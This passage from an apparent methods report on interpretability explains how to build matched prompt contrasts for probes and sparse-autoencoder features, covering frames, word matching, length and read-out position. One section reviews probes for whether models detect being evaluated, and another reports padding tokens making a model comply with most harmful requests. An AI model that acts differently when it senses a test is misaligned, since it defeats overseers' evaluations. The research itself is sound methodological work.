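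Seshadri and colleagues measured model outputs rather than activations. All of these studies used small models from 2020 or earlier, so the effect sizes may differ in current models. Still, there is little reason to assume that a frame is neutral because it looks empty.

### Rejecting frames that favour one side

Some frames are easy to reject on sight. "A piece of X is" suits materials, and "the theory of X" suits abstract subjects. For less obvious cases, Delobelle and colleagues provide a numerical measure. They left the slot blank, had BERT assign a probability to every word that could fill it, and compared the probabilities P in one frame with the probabilities Q in another:

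D(P‖Q) = Σ_w P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w)).

The relative entropy is zero when the two frames predict the same words with the same probabilities. Delobelle and colleagues used "This is the X" as the reference frame and calculated the relative entropy both over the full vocabulary and over gendered words alone.

| Frame | All words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| "That is the X" | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| "The X is a person" | 2.35 | 0.17 |
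| "The X is a", then a second blank | 2.57 | 0.83 |
| "The X is an engineer" | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| "The X is a nurse with superior technical skills" | 5.02 | 0.72 |

Over the full vocabulary, the two frames about occupations are furthest from the reference frame, as expected. Over gendered words, the frame with a second blank, which earlier researchers had treated as neutral, is further from the reference than the sentence about a nurse. A researcher should therefore compare frames on words related to the contrast as well as on the full vocabulary. The measure cannot show which side of the contrast a frame favours, and the reference frame may itself favour one side.

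GPT-2 and Gemma process text from left to right, so they cannot use later words to fill a blank at the start of a sentence. For these models, a researcher can instead calculate the log probability of each complete prompt and, in each frame, subtract the average for concrete nouns from the average for abstract nouns. Rare words lower the probability in every frame, so comparing the gaps across frames is more useful than comparing them with zero. If the gaps in three frames are −1.0, −1.2 and −6.0, the third frame fits the abstract nouns much worse than the others and is probably unsuitable. Passing this check does not make a frame neutral, because activations can also differ in ways that barely affect these probabilities.

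### Four nouns in three frames

Suppose a researcher wants to compare the concrete nouns "limestone" and "hammer" with the abstract nouns "immigration" and "justice". The candidate frames are "X is", "Tell me about X." and "She weighed the X".

"Hammer" is a count noun, so it needs an article, but "A hammer is" would add a word to only one of the concrete prompts. The plural would change "is" to "are". The simplest solution is to replace "hammer" with "copper", so that all four nouns can stand alone. A study that needs count nouns could use them on both sides with "The X is". "A X is" is less convenient because nouns that begin with a vowel sound need "an", which changes the frame text.

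| Frame | limestone | copper | immigration | justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X is" | natural | natural | natural | natural |
| "Tell me about X." | natural | natural | natural | natural |
| "She weighed the X" | natural | natural | odd | odd |
| Repair: "She read about X yesterday" | natural | natural | natural | natural |

"She weighed the X" is odd with abstract nouns, as "She dropped the immigration" was earlier. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 4 when a sentence is odd and 0 otherwise. Its average over the three original frames is 0 for the concrete nouns and 4/3 for the abstract ones. The additive model then fits concept effects of −0.67 and +0.67, even though the coordinate depends only on oddness. The contrast is false even though the grid is complete and the frame text is the same on both sides.

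Replacing "weighed" with "considered" would reverse the problem, because "She considered the justice" is strange but "She considered the copper" is stranger in most contexts. "She read about X yesterday" works with all four nouns, so the oddness coordinate is 0 for each of them.

Real prompt sets are too large for one person to judge reliably by eye. Seshadri and colleagues asked a small group of language-processing experts to review their reworded frames, and kept those that a majority approved. Reviewers can check a concept grid the same way, preferably without knowing which contrast it will test. They can also use log probabilities to find the least likely prompts.

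If a noun fails in only one frame, the researcher should remove either that noun or that frame from the whole grid. Deleting only the bad prompt would leave the two sides with different shares of each frame.

### Building the grid and checking its text

A program can put every noun into every frame and confirm that each combination appears exactly once. With 100 nouns and ten frames, this gives 1,000 prompts. *I'm sorry to hear that* combined every descriptor with every noun and template in the same way to make 460,000 prompts. Depending on the grammar, its descriptors come before the noun or after it (as in "people who are deaf"), so a complete set of combinations can still contain differences in word order.

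The program removes the concept word from each prompt and checks that the remaining text is identical, byte for byte, across all prompts in the same frame. This catches extra spaces, curly quotation marks and different line endings, which are hard to see on a screen. The program should also compare the frame's tokens, because some tokenizers join a space or punctuation mark to the neighbouring word.

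Such small differences can affect results. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, added an automatic comparison of prompt bytes after corrupted line endings changed a result. The study examines whether models represent being tested, so the task stays fixed and the wording around it carries the concept. Noël wrote six wordings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired every test wording with every ordinary-use wording, giving 36 contrasts around identical tasks. Both sides had to vary because a single ordinary-use wording would have left its own peculiarities in every contrast.

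### When a concept comes with its own format

Being tested is a property of a whole prompt, so no single word in a template slot can represent it. The usual contrast, between benchmark questions and real users' messages, confounds being tested with layout. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for this contrast on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe they selected separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.816. A classifier that used only length scored 0.584, and one that counted special characters scored 0.598.

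Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had found meaningful features of being tested. However, they noticed that the prompts it labelled as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it could label maths questions from real users as tests. Layouts differ in more than length and special characters, so beating those baselines does not rule out layout as the explanation.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, by Viliana Devbunova, crosses context (evaluation or ordinary deployment) with format (benchmark or casual), which gives four cells. Ordinary datasets already existed for two of them, and the other two needed a substitute or a rewrite.

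| Format | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test knowledge, science and maths | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual | First turns from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | First user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

DeepSeek-V3, a language model, first sorted each user message by which of the three benchmarks it resembled, if any. It then rewrote each suitable message in the matching benchmark's format. For MMLU, for example, it had to provide exactly four options without marking the right one, keep the user's original purpose and avoid any mention of a test. Finally, Devbunova removed answers that the rewriting had accidentally added, such as a completed "Answer:" field.

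Before that last stage removed the leaked answers, a probe trained on the usual contrast labelled 55% to 70% of the rewritten messages as evaluation. Afterwards, it labelled 94% to 95% as evaluation. The leaked answers had hidden part of the effect of format, presumably because the original benchmark questions did not contain answers.

Devbunova used the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model and read the activation at the last token. At each of ten layers, she trained two kinds of logistic-regression probe. The standard probe learned only from the usual contrast between benchmark evaluation and casual deployment prompts, which were matched for length. The paired probe learned from all four cells. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24:

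| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

At every layer in the published results, the standard probe behaved like a detector of benchmark layout, labelling between 94.3% and 94.6% of the rewritten messages as evaluation. The paired probe's error on these prompts stayed between 4.8% and 7.2%. When DeepSeek-V3 made the user messages formal but left them in free form, the standard probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation, compared with 88% to 91% when they were both formal and in benchmark format, so formal style was not the cause.

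The study shows more convincingly that the standard probe fails than that the paired probe works. It covers one model, and two of its four cells only approximate what they are meant to represent. The first turn of a MuTual dialogue may contain nothing to suggest a test. A user's question rewritten with four options looks very much like a test question, so the 94.5% counts as an error only because the texts are labeled by source.

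This makes the paired probe's score of 100% on casual evaluation prompts hard to interpret. Devbunova trained the probe on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest, so the training and test prompts came from the same four sources. The probe could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues, or DeepSeek-V3's writing style, without representing evaluation. It also labelled none of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation, although researchers use these prompts to test models.

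A stricter study would test the probe on sources it had not trained on and pass the prompts in all four cells through the same rewriting model. With the existing data, a researcher could run a simpler check by training a linear probe to separate benchmark evaluation and casual deployment from casual evaluation and benchmark deployment. Each group contains both contexts and both formats. If activations contained only a context effect and a format effect, the two groups would have the same average activation and the probe should fail. If it succeeded, the activations would contain something else that identifies the cells, such as traces of the four sources.

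Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked models whether Devbunova's prompts were evaluations. Across 32 runs with open models, the best AUROC was only 0.622. The Llama model that Devbunova had probed scored 0.491 on these prompts, about the same as guessing, and 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. It labelled most benchmark-style prompts as evaluation wherever they came from.

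A probe may succeed where the model's own answers fail because the model represents the context internally but does not use it in its answers. Nayan and colleagues favour this explanation because their own probes, on a different dataset, kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after rewording that sharply reduced a model's accuracy. However, they reworded the prompts without crossing context and format, so other differences between the two classes could have remained. Source recognition would also explain the probe's success, and the published results do not settle which explanation is right.

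The same approach works for other concepts that come with a particular format. The researcher lists the combinations of concept and format, fills the missing ones with rewrites or new material, and checks whether the rewriting introduced anything else. Some combinations may be impossible to fill convincingly. If the dataset has only benchmark-style evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts, context and format always vary together, and no later correction of the activations can separate their effects.

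## Matching vocabulary and length on the two sides

Crossing every concept with every frame cancels the frame effects, but the words in the slot still differ between the two sides, partly because of the concept and partly for other lexical reasons. For example, most of the abstract nouns might end in "-tion" while most of the concrete ones are short everyday words. A probe could then separate the two sides without using abstractness.

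Unevenly distributed words affect the averages in the same way as unevenly distributed frames. If "argument" appears in 80% of the abstract prompts and 10% of the concrete ones, the difference of means includes 70% of whatever "argument" adds to an activation.

### Features that follow particular words

SAE features often respond to one word, or even to one form of it. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines the four features active on the word "growing" in one example, and the top two track the "-ing" form of "grow". *ScopeSAE* (2026) has a rubric for sorting features by what triggers them: one word and its close relatives, a meaning that different words share, a role in the context such as contrast or causation, or punctuation and fragments. A feature triggered by one word and its relatives, or by punctuation and fragments, can separate two sets of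 prompts perfectly without being evidence about the concept.

Features that follow meaning seem to be a minority. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 features at random from a standard SAE for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each feature, they examined ten contexts, all from different documents, in which it was strongly active. A feature passed if at least six of the contexts shared a concept and the pattern couldn't be explained by a surface rule such as a fixed phrase. Only 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% for an SAE trained on activations averaged over a stretch of text. They also removed cue words such as "wait" and tried to detect backtracking, where one line of reasoning is abandoned for another. The standard SAE found under 5% of the cases, and the one trained on averages found 66%.

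*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by George Ma and colleagues, offers a possible reason. Suppose every reasoning passage adds two parts to the activation. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", with length 1 in a fixed direction. The other has about the same length but spreads over 100 other directions and changes with the wording. In the simplified SAE that they analyse, the penalty on non-zero weights shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue keeps a weight of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1 each, so about 95% of them become zero and the second part keeps about 1% of its squared length. The SAE therefore keeps the recurring word but loses most of the varied expression of the reasoning, even though the activation contained both.

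### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues then tested whether a few words could explain which features a contrast picks out. They sampled 1,000 texts from each of two collections of worked reasoning and 1,000 from general web text. They cut every text to 64 tokens so that length could not separate the two sides. For each SAE feature, they took the highest activation in each text and computed Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. They kept the 100 features with the largest d as candidates.

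Next, they found the tokens that activated each candidate feature most strongly and inserted a few into the web texts. They tried three single tokens, two pairs, one run of three, and tokens together with the words that usually come before them. A feature that represents reasoning should respond little to a web page with three extra words. They computed d again, this time between the altered and unaltered web texts, and kept the strongest result for each feature. They counted a d of at least 0.8 as a large effect and at least 0.2 as a small one.

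| Model | Candidates with a large effect | Candidates with at least a small effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

The ranges cover different layers and the two reasoning collections. The paper's headline figure of 45% to 90% comes from the first three models and includes small effects. Across all settings for those models, an average of 44% of candidates showed a large effect and 74% showed at least a small one. Large effects were rare in Gemma 2, so the severity of the problem depends a lot on the model and its SAEs.

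The comparison also has a weakness in its baseline, which was untouched text. Text with three random words inserted would have been a better baseline, because any insertion disturbs a passage. In the setting for which Ma and colleagues give raw activations (Gemma 3 12B, layer 22), inserting words raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. They describe this as parity, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text.

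When the inserted words did not explain a candidate feature, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote two kinds of counterexamples. It wrote texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that were meant not to. None of the 248 features tested in the first three models qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard is strict, since Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature and could stop after three successes of each kind. Ma and colleagues conclude that a contrast alone is not enough evidence to call a feature a reasoning feature. They allow that some features may mix cue words with reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread over many features.

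### Measuring the gap from the text alone

Probes on whole activations can have the same problem, and moving to another layer may not help. Wang and colleagues' malicious-request classifiers relied on sentence form and alarming words. They tried the first, middle and last layers of Gemma 3 4B, and accuracy on datasets the classifiers had not been trained on was between 24% and 38% at all three layers.

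A researcher can estimate how well the text alone distinguishes the two sides by training a classifier on the prompts without using activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses four such baselines for a contrast between safe and unsafe prompts. Their respective inputs are single words, single words plus adjacent pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the number of characters. The classifier trained on character sequences performed best of the four.

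For a concept contrast, the classifier should be trained on some concept words and tested on others. If the two sides share their frames, nothing a word-counting classifier learns in training will then help it with the test words, and it should score an AUROC of about 0.5. A higher score means that the sides differ somewhere outside the slot, or that the slot contains phrases with recurring words. The character classifier can still do better than chance because it picks up endings such as "-ity", so its score is a reasonable measure of how much the two sides differ in spelling.

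Beating these baselines is good evidence that a probe uses more than vocabulary. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes on Llama 3.1 8B that predict which kinds of capability a request needs. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes beat a word-counting classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the kind of capability. The activations evidently contained information beyond word counts, although that information could be word order or layout.

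### What to match

| Property | What a mismatch can do | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | Moves the read-out position | Run the model's own tokenizer on the full prompt |
| Splitting into subwords | Activates features for fragments on one side | Compare the pieces, with the same capital letter and leading space as in the prompt |
| Frequency | Separates familiar words from rare ones | Use a word-frequency list, on a log scale |
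| Part of speech | Separates nouns from words that are often verbs or adjectives | Use a dictionary or a tagged corpus |
| Number of senses | Mixes several meanings on one side | Count the entries in WordNet, a database of English word senses |
| Concreteness, if it is not the contrast | Adds a second contrast in meaning | Use human ratings |
| Spelling | Gives one side a common ending or prefix | Count letters and run the character classifier |

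Matching word counts does not reliably match token counts. Capitalizing a noun can also change how the tokenizer splits it, so token counts need to be checked separately for each frame.

Frequency lists come from subtitles, books or web pages, and most developers don't publish their training data, so frequency can be matched only approximately. Concreteness ratings are easier to find. Marc Brysbaert and colleagues published ratings for about 40,000 English words in 2014, on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). In a contrast between moral and immoral acts, these ratings help researchers avoid pairing a more concrete word like "theft" with a more abstract one like "integrity".

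Spelling can affect which features activate, since SAEs have features for letters, such as the "letter m" feature in the audit of Gemma 3 270M below. The title *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature that responds to two words that share their first four letters and little else. The paper replicates Anthropic's SAE work using Llama 3.1, and it also reports that features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. This matters for Jaccard similarity, which counts two near-identical features as completely different.

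Researchers can rarely match the two sides on everything. Many English abstract nouns are formed by adding a suffix to an adjective or verb, so a set of short abstract nouns without suffixes is slightly unrepresentative. Matching makes the contrast cleaner but limits the claim to words like those in the set. A sensible order is to match token count exactly, then frequency and part of speech closely, and to report the remaining differences.

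### Concepts without a word of their own

Linguists use "lexical gap" in another sense, for a concept that a language has no single word for, which is called a missing word here. A researcher contrasting unmet bodily needs with met ones can pair "hungry" with "full" and "tired" with "rested", but English has no everyday word for someone who is no longer thirsty. The met side needs a phrase instead, so the missing word produces a lexical gap in this report's sense, as well as a difference in length.

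One option is to paraphrase both sides, using "wanting a drink" against "having had enough to drink", and to do the same for food and sleep. This brings the lengths closer and gives the items within each side the same form. But "wanting" now appears in every item on one side and "enough" in every item on the other, so the paraphrase adds a second frame that differs between the two sides.

Dropping the item avoids all of these problems but makes the set smaller. It also narrows the claim, because concepts that have their own word are probably the ones people mention most.

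The researcher can also keep the word on one side and use several paraphrases on the other, such as "no longer thirsty", "having drunk enough" and "with thirst quenched". Averaging over them reduces the effect of each phrase's peculiarities, but not the effect of what they share, including being phrases rather than single words. The paraphrases also add variation, since rewording alone changes which features are active.

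If only one or two items have missing words, it is best to drop those items. If the missing words are the subject of the study, it is better to paraphrase both sides, with at least two wordings for each so that no single word identifies either side.

### "Not happy"

Using negation in place of a missing word can hide a real contrast and produce a false one. "Not happy" contains "happy", so any feature that responds to the word itself may be active on both sides, while "not" appears on only one side.

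Suppose "happy" contributes (2, 0) to an activation, "not" contributes (0, 3), and the model adds the two. "Happy" then gives (2, 0) and "not happy" gives (2, 3), so subtracting the second from the first gives (0, −3). The happiness component cancels, and the resulting direction represents only negation. Real models combine the two words to some extent, but the "not" component remains unless the study's design removes it.

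The solution is to cross negation with the concept, putting "happy" and "not sad" on one side and "sad" and "not happy" on the other. Each side then has one "not" and one mention of each adjective, so the effects of the separate words cancel and only the combined meaning is left. The remaining difference between the sides is likely to be weaker than for plain "happy" and "sad", because someone who is not sad may only feel neutral.

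Prefixes are a milder form of the same problem. A tokenizer may split "unhappy" or "dishonesty" into a negative prefix and the positive word.

### How length gets into an activation

When activations are read at the last token, prompts of different lengths are read at different positions. GPT-2 adds stored position vectors to its token embeddings, while Gemma and Llama use position inside the attention calculation. A model could represent position even without either method. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves this by constructing a first layer that attends equally to all tokens so far and averages a value of 1 from the start marker with a value of 0 from every other token. The output is 1/4 at the fourth token and 1/7 at the seventh, so the activation contains the position. The proof does not establish that trained models represent position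 this way.

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) separates the position component in trained models with an equation very close to the additive model:

h(c,t) = m + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_ct.

Here pos_t is the average activation at position t over many texts, minus the overall mean, and ctx_c is the corresponding effect of the text. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) similarly separates a positional vector from a semantic one. If the abstract prompts all end at the sixth token and the concrete ones at the fourth, the difference of means includes pos_6 − pos_4, regardless of which nouns the prompts contain.

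Even meaningless extra tokens can change activations. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, put between 1 and 128 padding tokens in front of prompts for ten instruction-tuned models and had the models process them as real text. Activations moved substantially in both Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, and much less in the Gemma models. The difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts moved in much the same way. Llama 3.1 8B, which changed less on this measure, mostly refused harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens but complied with 77.5% of them with 128. The experiment changes position and content together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect is due to each.

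### Four ways to equalise length

The cleanest method is to choose words so that every prompt in a frame has the same number of tokens. This introduces a selection effect, because single-token words tend to be common. It also ties the prompt set to one tokenizer, so a set that matches in Gemma may not match in Llama.

Padding is usually not a substitute for writing prompts of equal length. Software that runs several prompts at once adds padding tokens to make them equally long, along with a mask that makes the model ignore those tokens. With a correct mask, the model still processes a four-token prompt as four tokens, so the lengths remain unmatched. If the mask is missing, the model processes the padding as text, an error that Himelstein and colleagues simulated. They note that the mask is easy to omit in a widely used software library.

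*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that padding in front of a word can change the word's position, while padding after it does not. But if the padding is at the end, code that reads the last entry reads a padding token instead of the last word. Running the prompts one at a time avoids both errors. Filler words ("Well, copper is") do lengthen the prompt, but adding them to only one side of the comparison creates a new difference in vocabulary.

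When individual prompts can't be matched for length, histogram matching can equalise the distribution of lengths by keeping the smaller count at each length. Suppose 100 abstract prompts include 10 with four tokens, 30 with five and 60 with six, while the counts for 100 concrete prompts are 50, 30 and 20. The researcher keeps 10, 30 and 20 from each side. The distributions are now identical, but 40% of the prompts are gone, and short abstract prompts and long concrete ones are overrepresented. In a crossed design, the researcher has to remove whole concepts, or the two sides will no longer use each frame equally often. Matching lengths also doesn't remove other confounds. For example, the standard probe still learned layout on Devbunova's length-matched prompts.

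Statistical adjustment keeps all the prompts. The researcher estimates how an activation or probe score changes with length and subtracts that effect. This works only if the lengths on the two sides overlap. Suppose a prompt scores 1 for every token, plus 2 if it is abstract. If all the abstract prompts have six tokens and all the concrete ones have four, their scores are 8 and 4. A line through these scores has a slope of 2 per token, so subtracting it removes the whole difference, although half of that difference came from the concept. If lengths vary within each side, the researcher can estimate the slope there and get the correct value of 1. Even then, the effect of position may not be linear.

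### Length and word overlap in a study of grammaticality

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, measured the influence of length and vocabulary alongside probe accuracy. They tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probes were difference-of-means directions between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Most of the data came from pairs with minimal differences, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", so the two sides already shared most of their vocabulary.

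A probe trained on one kind of error might work on another only because the sentences look alike. To check this, Li and Kim trained a probe on each of 40 datasets, each containing one type of error, and tested it on all 40. For every pair of datasets, they measured the relative entropy between the length distributions (as Delobelle and colleagues did for frames), the percentage of words in common, and the average cosine similarity between the sentences' activations.

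All three measures were related to accuracy. Accuracy at the final punctuation mark was 6.6 points higher on average when the training and test data concerned the same grammatical phenomenon. However, when Li and Kim removed the part of accuracy that the three measures could explain, the remainder was still well above that of probes trained on shuffled labels. Surface similarity therefore explains only part of the probes' accuracy. Because the analysis compares training data with test data, it would not reveal a difference in length between the grammatical and ungrammatical sides of the same dataset.

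Another of Li and Kim's checks can be adapted to length. Models usually give grammatical sentences a higher probability, so Li and Kim reversed this confound by training probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. The largest drop in average accuracy for any model was 3.2 points. A researcher could likewise train a probe on short abstract and long concrete prompts, then test it on prompts with the opposite pattern, where a probe that depends on length should do worse than chance.

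The second check removes a confound's direction φ from the probe's direction θ:

θ_φ = θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ) φ.

Suppose the original direction θ is (6, 2) and φ, the average of long prompts minus short ones with the same concepts, is (1, 0). Removing the part of θ that lies along φ leaves (0, 2). Li and Kim removed directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties in this way, and their probes still worked almost as well. Removing the average of 26 other grammaticality directions reduced the probes to chance, which shows that the method can remove a signal that is present. The method removes only one direction, so a position effect that curves through several would partly remain.

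### Six pairs, before and after

Suppose a researcher starts with these six pairs of abstract and concrete nouns to use in frames such as "X is" and "Tell me about X." The letter counts are exact, while the token counts and frequencies are illustrative. Frequency is on the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of occurrences per billion words, so a gap of 1 means one word is ten times as common as the other. Each cell gives the abstract item first.

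| Before | Letters | Tokens | Frequency | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| freedom of speech / plastic | 15 / 7 | 3 / 1 | 3.6 / 4.6 | Phrase against word |
| responsibility / milk | 14 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 4.8 / 4.8 | Length in letters, suffix |
| dishonesty / granite | 10 / 7 | 2 / 1 | 3.2 / 3.6 | Negative prefix |
| courage / leather | 7 / 7 | 1 / 1 | 4.3 / 4.4 | None |
| wisdom / iron | 6 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 4.4 / 4.7 | "Iron" has several senses |
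| immigration / limestone | 11 / 9 | 1 / 2 | 4.6 / 3.5 | Frequency, splitting |

The researcher shortens the phrase, removes the prefix, and replaces words that have no good partner.

| After | Letters | Tokens | Frequency | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| freedom / plastic | 7 / 7 | 1 / 1 | 4.9 / 4.6 | Single word on both sides |
| luck / milk | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 5.0 / 4.8 | New abstract noun |
| honesty / granite | 7 / 7 | 1 / 1 | 3.9 / 3.6 | No prefix |
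| courage / leather | 7 / 7 | 1 / 1 | 4.3 / 4.4 | None |
| wisdom / cotton | 6 / 6 | 1 / 1 | 4.4 / 4.3 | New concrete noun |
| grief / flour | 5 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 4.1 / 4.0 | New pair |

The two words in every pair now have the same number of letters and tokens, whereas the abstract words used to average 10.5 letters and the concrete ones 6.3. The average frequency gap within a pair falls from 0.48 to 0.18, which helps if the researcher compares the two members of each pair by cosine. But a difference of means depends on the average frequency of each side, and those averages were 0.12 apart before and are 0.15 apart now. In the first set, "limestone" happened to offset the rare words on the abstract side. Another swap or two could bring the averages closer together as well.

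The character classifier would probably also use the ending "-dom", which "freedom" and "wisdom" share and none of the concrete nouns has. Replacing "wisdom" with "memory" removes this cue but makes the two sides less closely matched in word frequency.

The subject matter is harder to match. The concrete nouns are all materials or foods, and most of the abstract ones concern human character and feelings, so a direction computed from these pairs could represent people versus materials instead of abstract versus concrete. The researcher needs abstract nouns that have little to do with people, such as "gravity", and concrete nouns that are related to people, such as "blood" and "sweat".

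## Where to read activations and how to subtract the frame

Activations contain the frame even when the prompts are well matched. How much of the frame remains in the result depends on the position where the researcher reads the activations and on what they subtract. If the position is poorly chosen, part of the frame can remain after subtraction.

### The concept word, the last token and the average

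A left-to-right model can't attend to later text, so in "Tell me about limestone in one sentence", the words "in one sentence" have no effect on the activation at "limestone". Reading at the concept word therefore removes the effect of the frame text after it, but not of the frame text before it.

In a causal language model, the frames "X is", "X was" and "X can be described as" all give the same activation at X, provided the tokenizer splits X the same way each time. A researcher who reads that position and reports that a contrast held in all three frames has measured it only once. This problem doesn't arise in models such as BERT, where each position draws on the text on both sides.

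In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) read activations at the noun itself for 5,000 nouns in eight models, to compare the models' internal similarities with the models' own judgements of which nouns are related. When a tokenizer split a noun, they averaged over the pieces, although only the last piece can reflect the whole noun, because the model computes "Lim" before it reaches "estone". They left out the stored vectors before the first layer, which mostly reflect the identity of the token. The early layers probably also reflect token identity to some extent, so a difference in vocabulary between the two sides of a comparison is likely to matter more at the concept word than at a final "is", which is the same token on both sides.

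The whole frame and the likely next word both affect the activation at the last token. But this activation can also reflect a sense of the concept word that only the text after it makes clear.

An average over all tokens includes the frame's tokens. In "Tell me about X.", the activations at "Tell", "me" and "about" are identical for every concept, because X comes later. Suppose X and the full stop each contain a concept part of length 2, in the same direction. Averaged over the five tokens, the concept part has length 0.8. In "X is", both tokens contain the concept part, so its average length is still 2. The frame therefore changes the size of the concept effect. This is an interaction, so subtracting the frame's average can't correct it. Averaging only from X onward avoids this particular problem.

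Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared read-outs for whole sentences in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They paired each sentence with a "twin" that had the same grammatical structure but an unrelated meaning. Their similarity score measures whether sentences that are close neighbours have twins that are also close neighbours. It is 0 if the two sets of neighbours are unrelated and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match.

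When Acevedo and colleagues concatenated the activations of the last six tokens, the twins scored above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging the tokens lowered the twins' score, though it stayed above 0.4, and raised the score for paraphrases. The researchers suggest that this is because averaging discards word order, which twins share and paraphrases change. In informal tests, the last token alone gave similar patterns but a weaker signal. Averaging is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the influence of structure when studying whole sentences, but it does not eliminate that influence.

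### The first token in an average

Averaging over all tokens can also fail much more badly. While debugging a comparison of small models for *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that almost any two words, even a random pair, had a cosine of about 1.000. This happened because the first token's activation was so large that it dominated the average whatever the text was about. Cárdenas Piepereit excluded the first token from then on and reports that this was necessary for Qwen2 0.5B and Phi-3-mini. The preprint gives no table of the early values, but the explanation fits earlier reports of very large activations at fixed positions, including the first token.

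The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the first token's activation F has length 1,000, and the other n − 1 tokens average to a vector v of length 10, at right angles to F. The average over all n tokens is

(F + (n − 1)v) / n.

For two prompts of n tokens whose other tokens are unrelated, the cosine is

1000² / (1000² + (n − 1)² × 10²).

| Tokens in each prompt | Unrelated prompts | Exact opposites | Unrelated prompts, first token of length 200 |
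|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.962 |
| 20 | 0.965 | 0.930 | 0.526 |

Without the first token, unrelated prompts would score 0 at both lengths. With it, changing only the prompt length lowers the similarity from 0.998 to 0.965. If the abstract prompts have five tokens and the concrete ones have 20, the abstract concepts will look more alike, even though no two concepts in either group are related. The last column shows that a first token with a smaller norm can make the effect of prompt length much larger, even though the scores look less suspicious.

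A difference of means solves the problem only if the prompts on both sides have the same number of tokens. The first token contributes F/n to the average, and this contribution has norm 200 in a five-token prompt and 50 in a 20-token prompt. The difference between the two sides contains a first-token component of norm 150, while all the other tokens together contribute at most 17.5, so the direction would almost entirely represent prompt length.

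Excluding the first token loses no information about the concept if every prompt starts with the same special marker, because the activation there is identical in every prompt. If the tokenizer adds no marker, the first token of "Limestone is" belongs to the concept word. Excluding it then loses part of the concept, and including it brings back the artefact. Reading only at the concept word has the same problem when that word comes first. The researcher can avoid this by adding a marker or choosing a frame that starts with another word.

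Excluding the first token does not remove everything that unrelated prompts share. In one layer of Phi-3-mini, Cárdenas Piepereit's baseline cosine for shuffled word pairs was still 0.805 after the exclusion, while synonym pairs averaged 0.689. There were only 12 synonym pairs, so their lower average means little, but raw cosines still need correcting when the baseline is this high.

### When the measure changes the verdict

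Two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activations. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, the third part of the "Black Box Made Less Opaque" series on LessWrong, tests whether SAE features follow a text's surface form or its topic. The author wrote the same content in different forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight", and ran 688 texts through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. The texts covered seven categories, including simple maths, Python and non-English phrases.

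The first measure used only "specialist" features, which respond to many texts in one category and form and to few texts in other categories. For each pair of forms of the same content, the author took the five best specialists for each form and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets. The second measure was the cosine between texts, computed from the weights of all the SAE features.

| Measure | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
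|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of specialists, same topic in different forms | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| Pairs of forms with no specialist in common | 6 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
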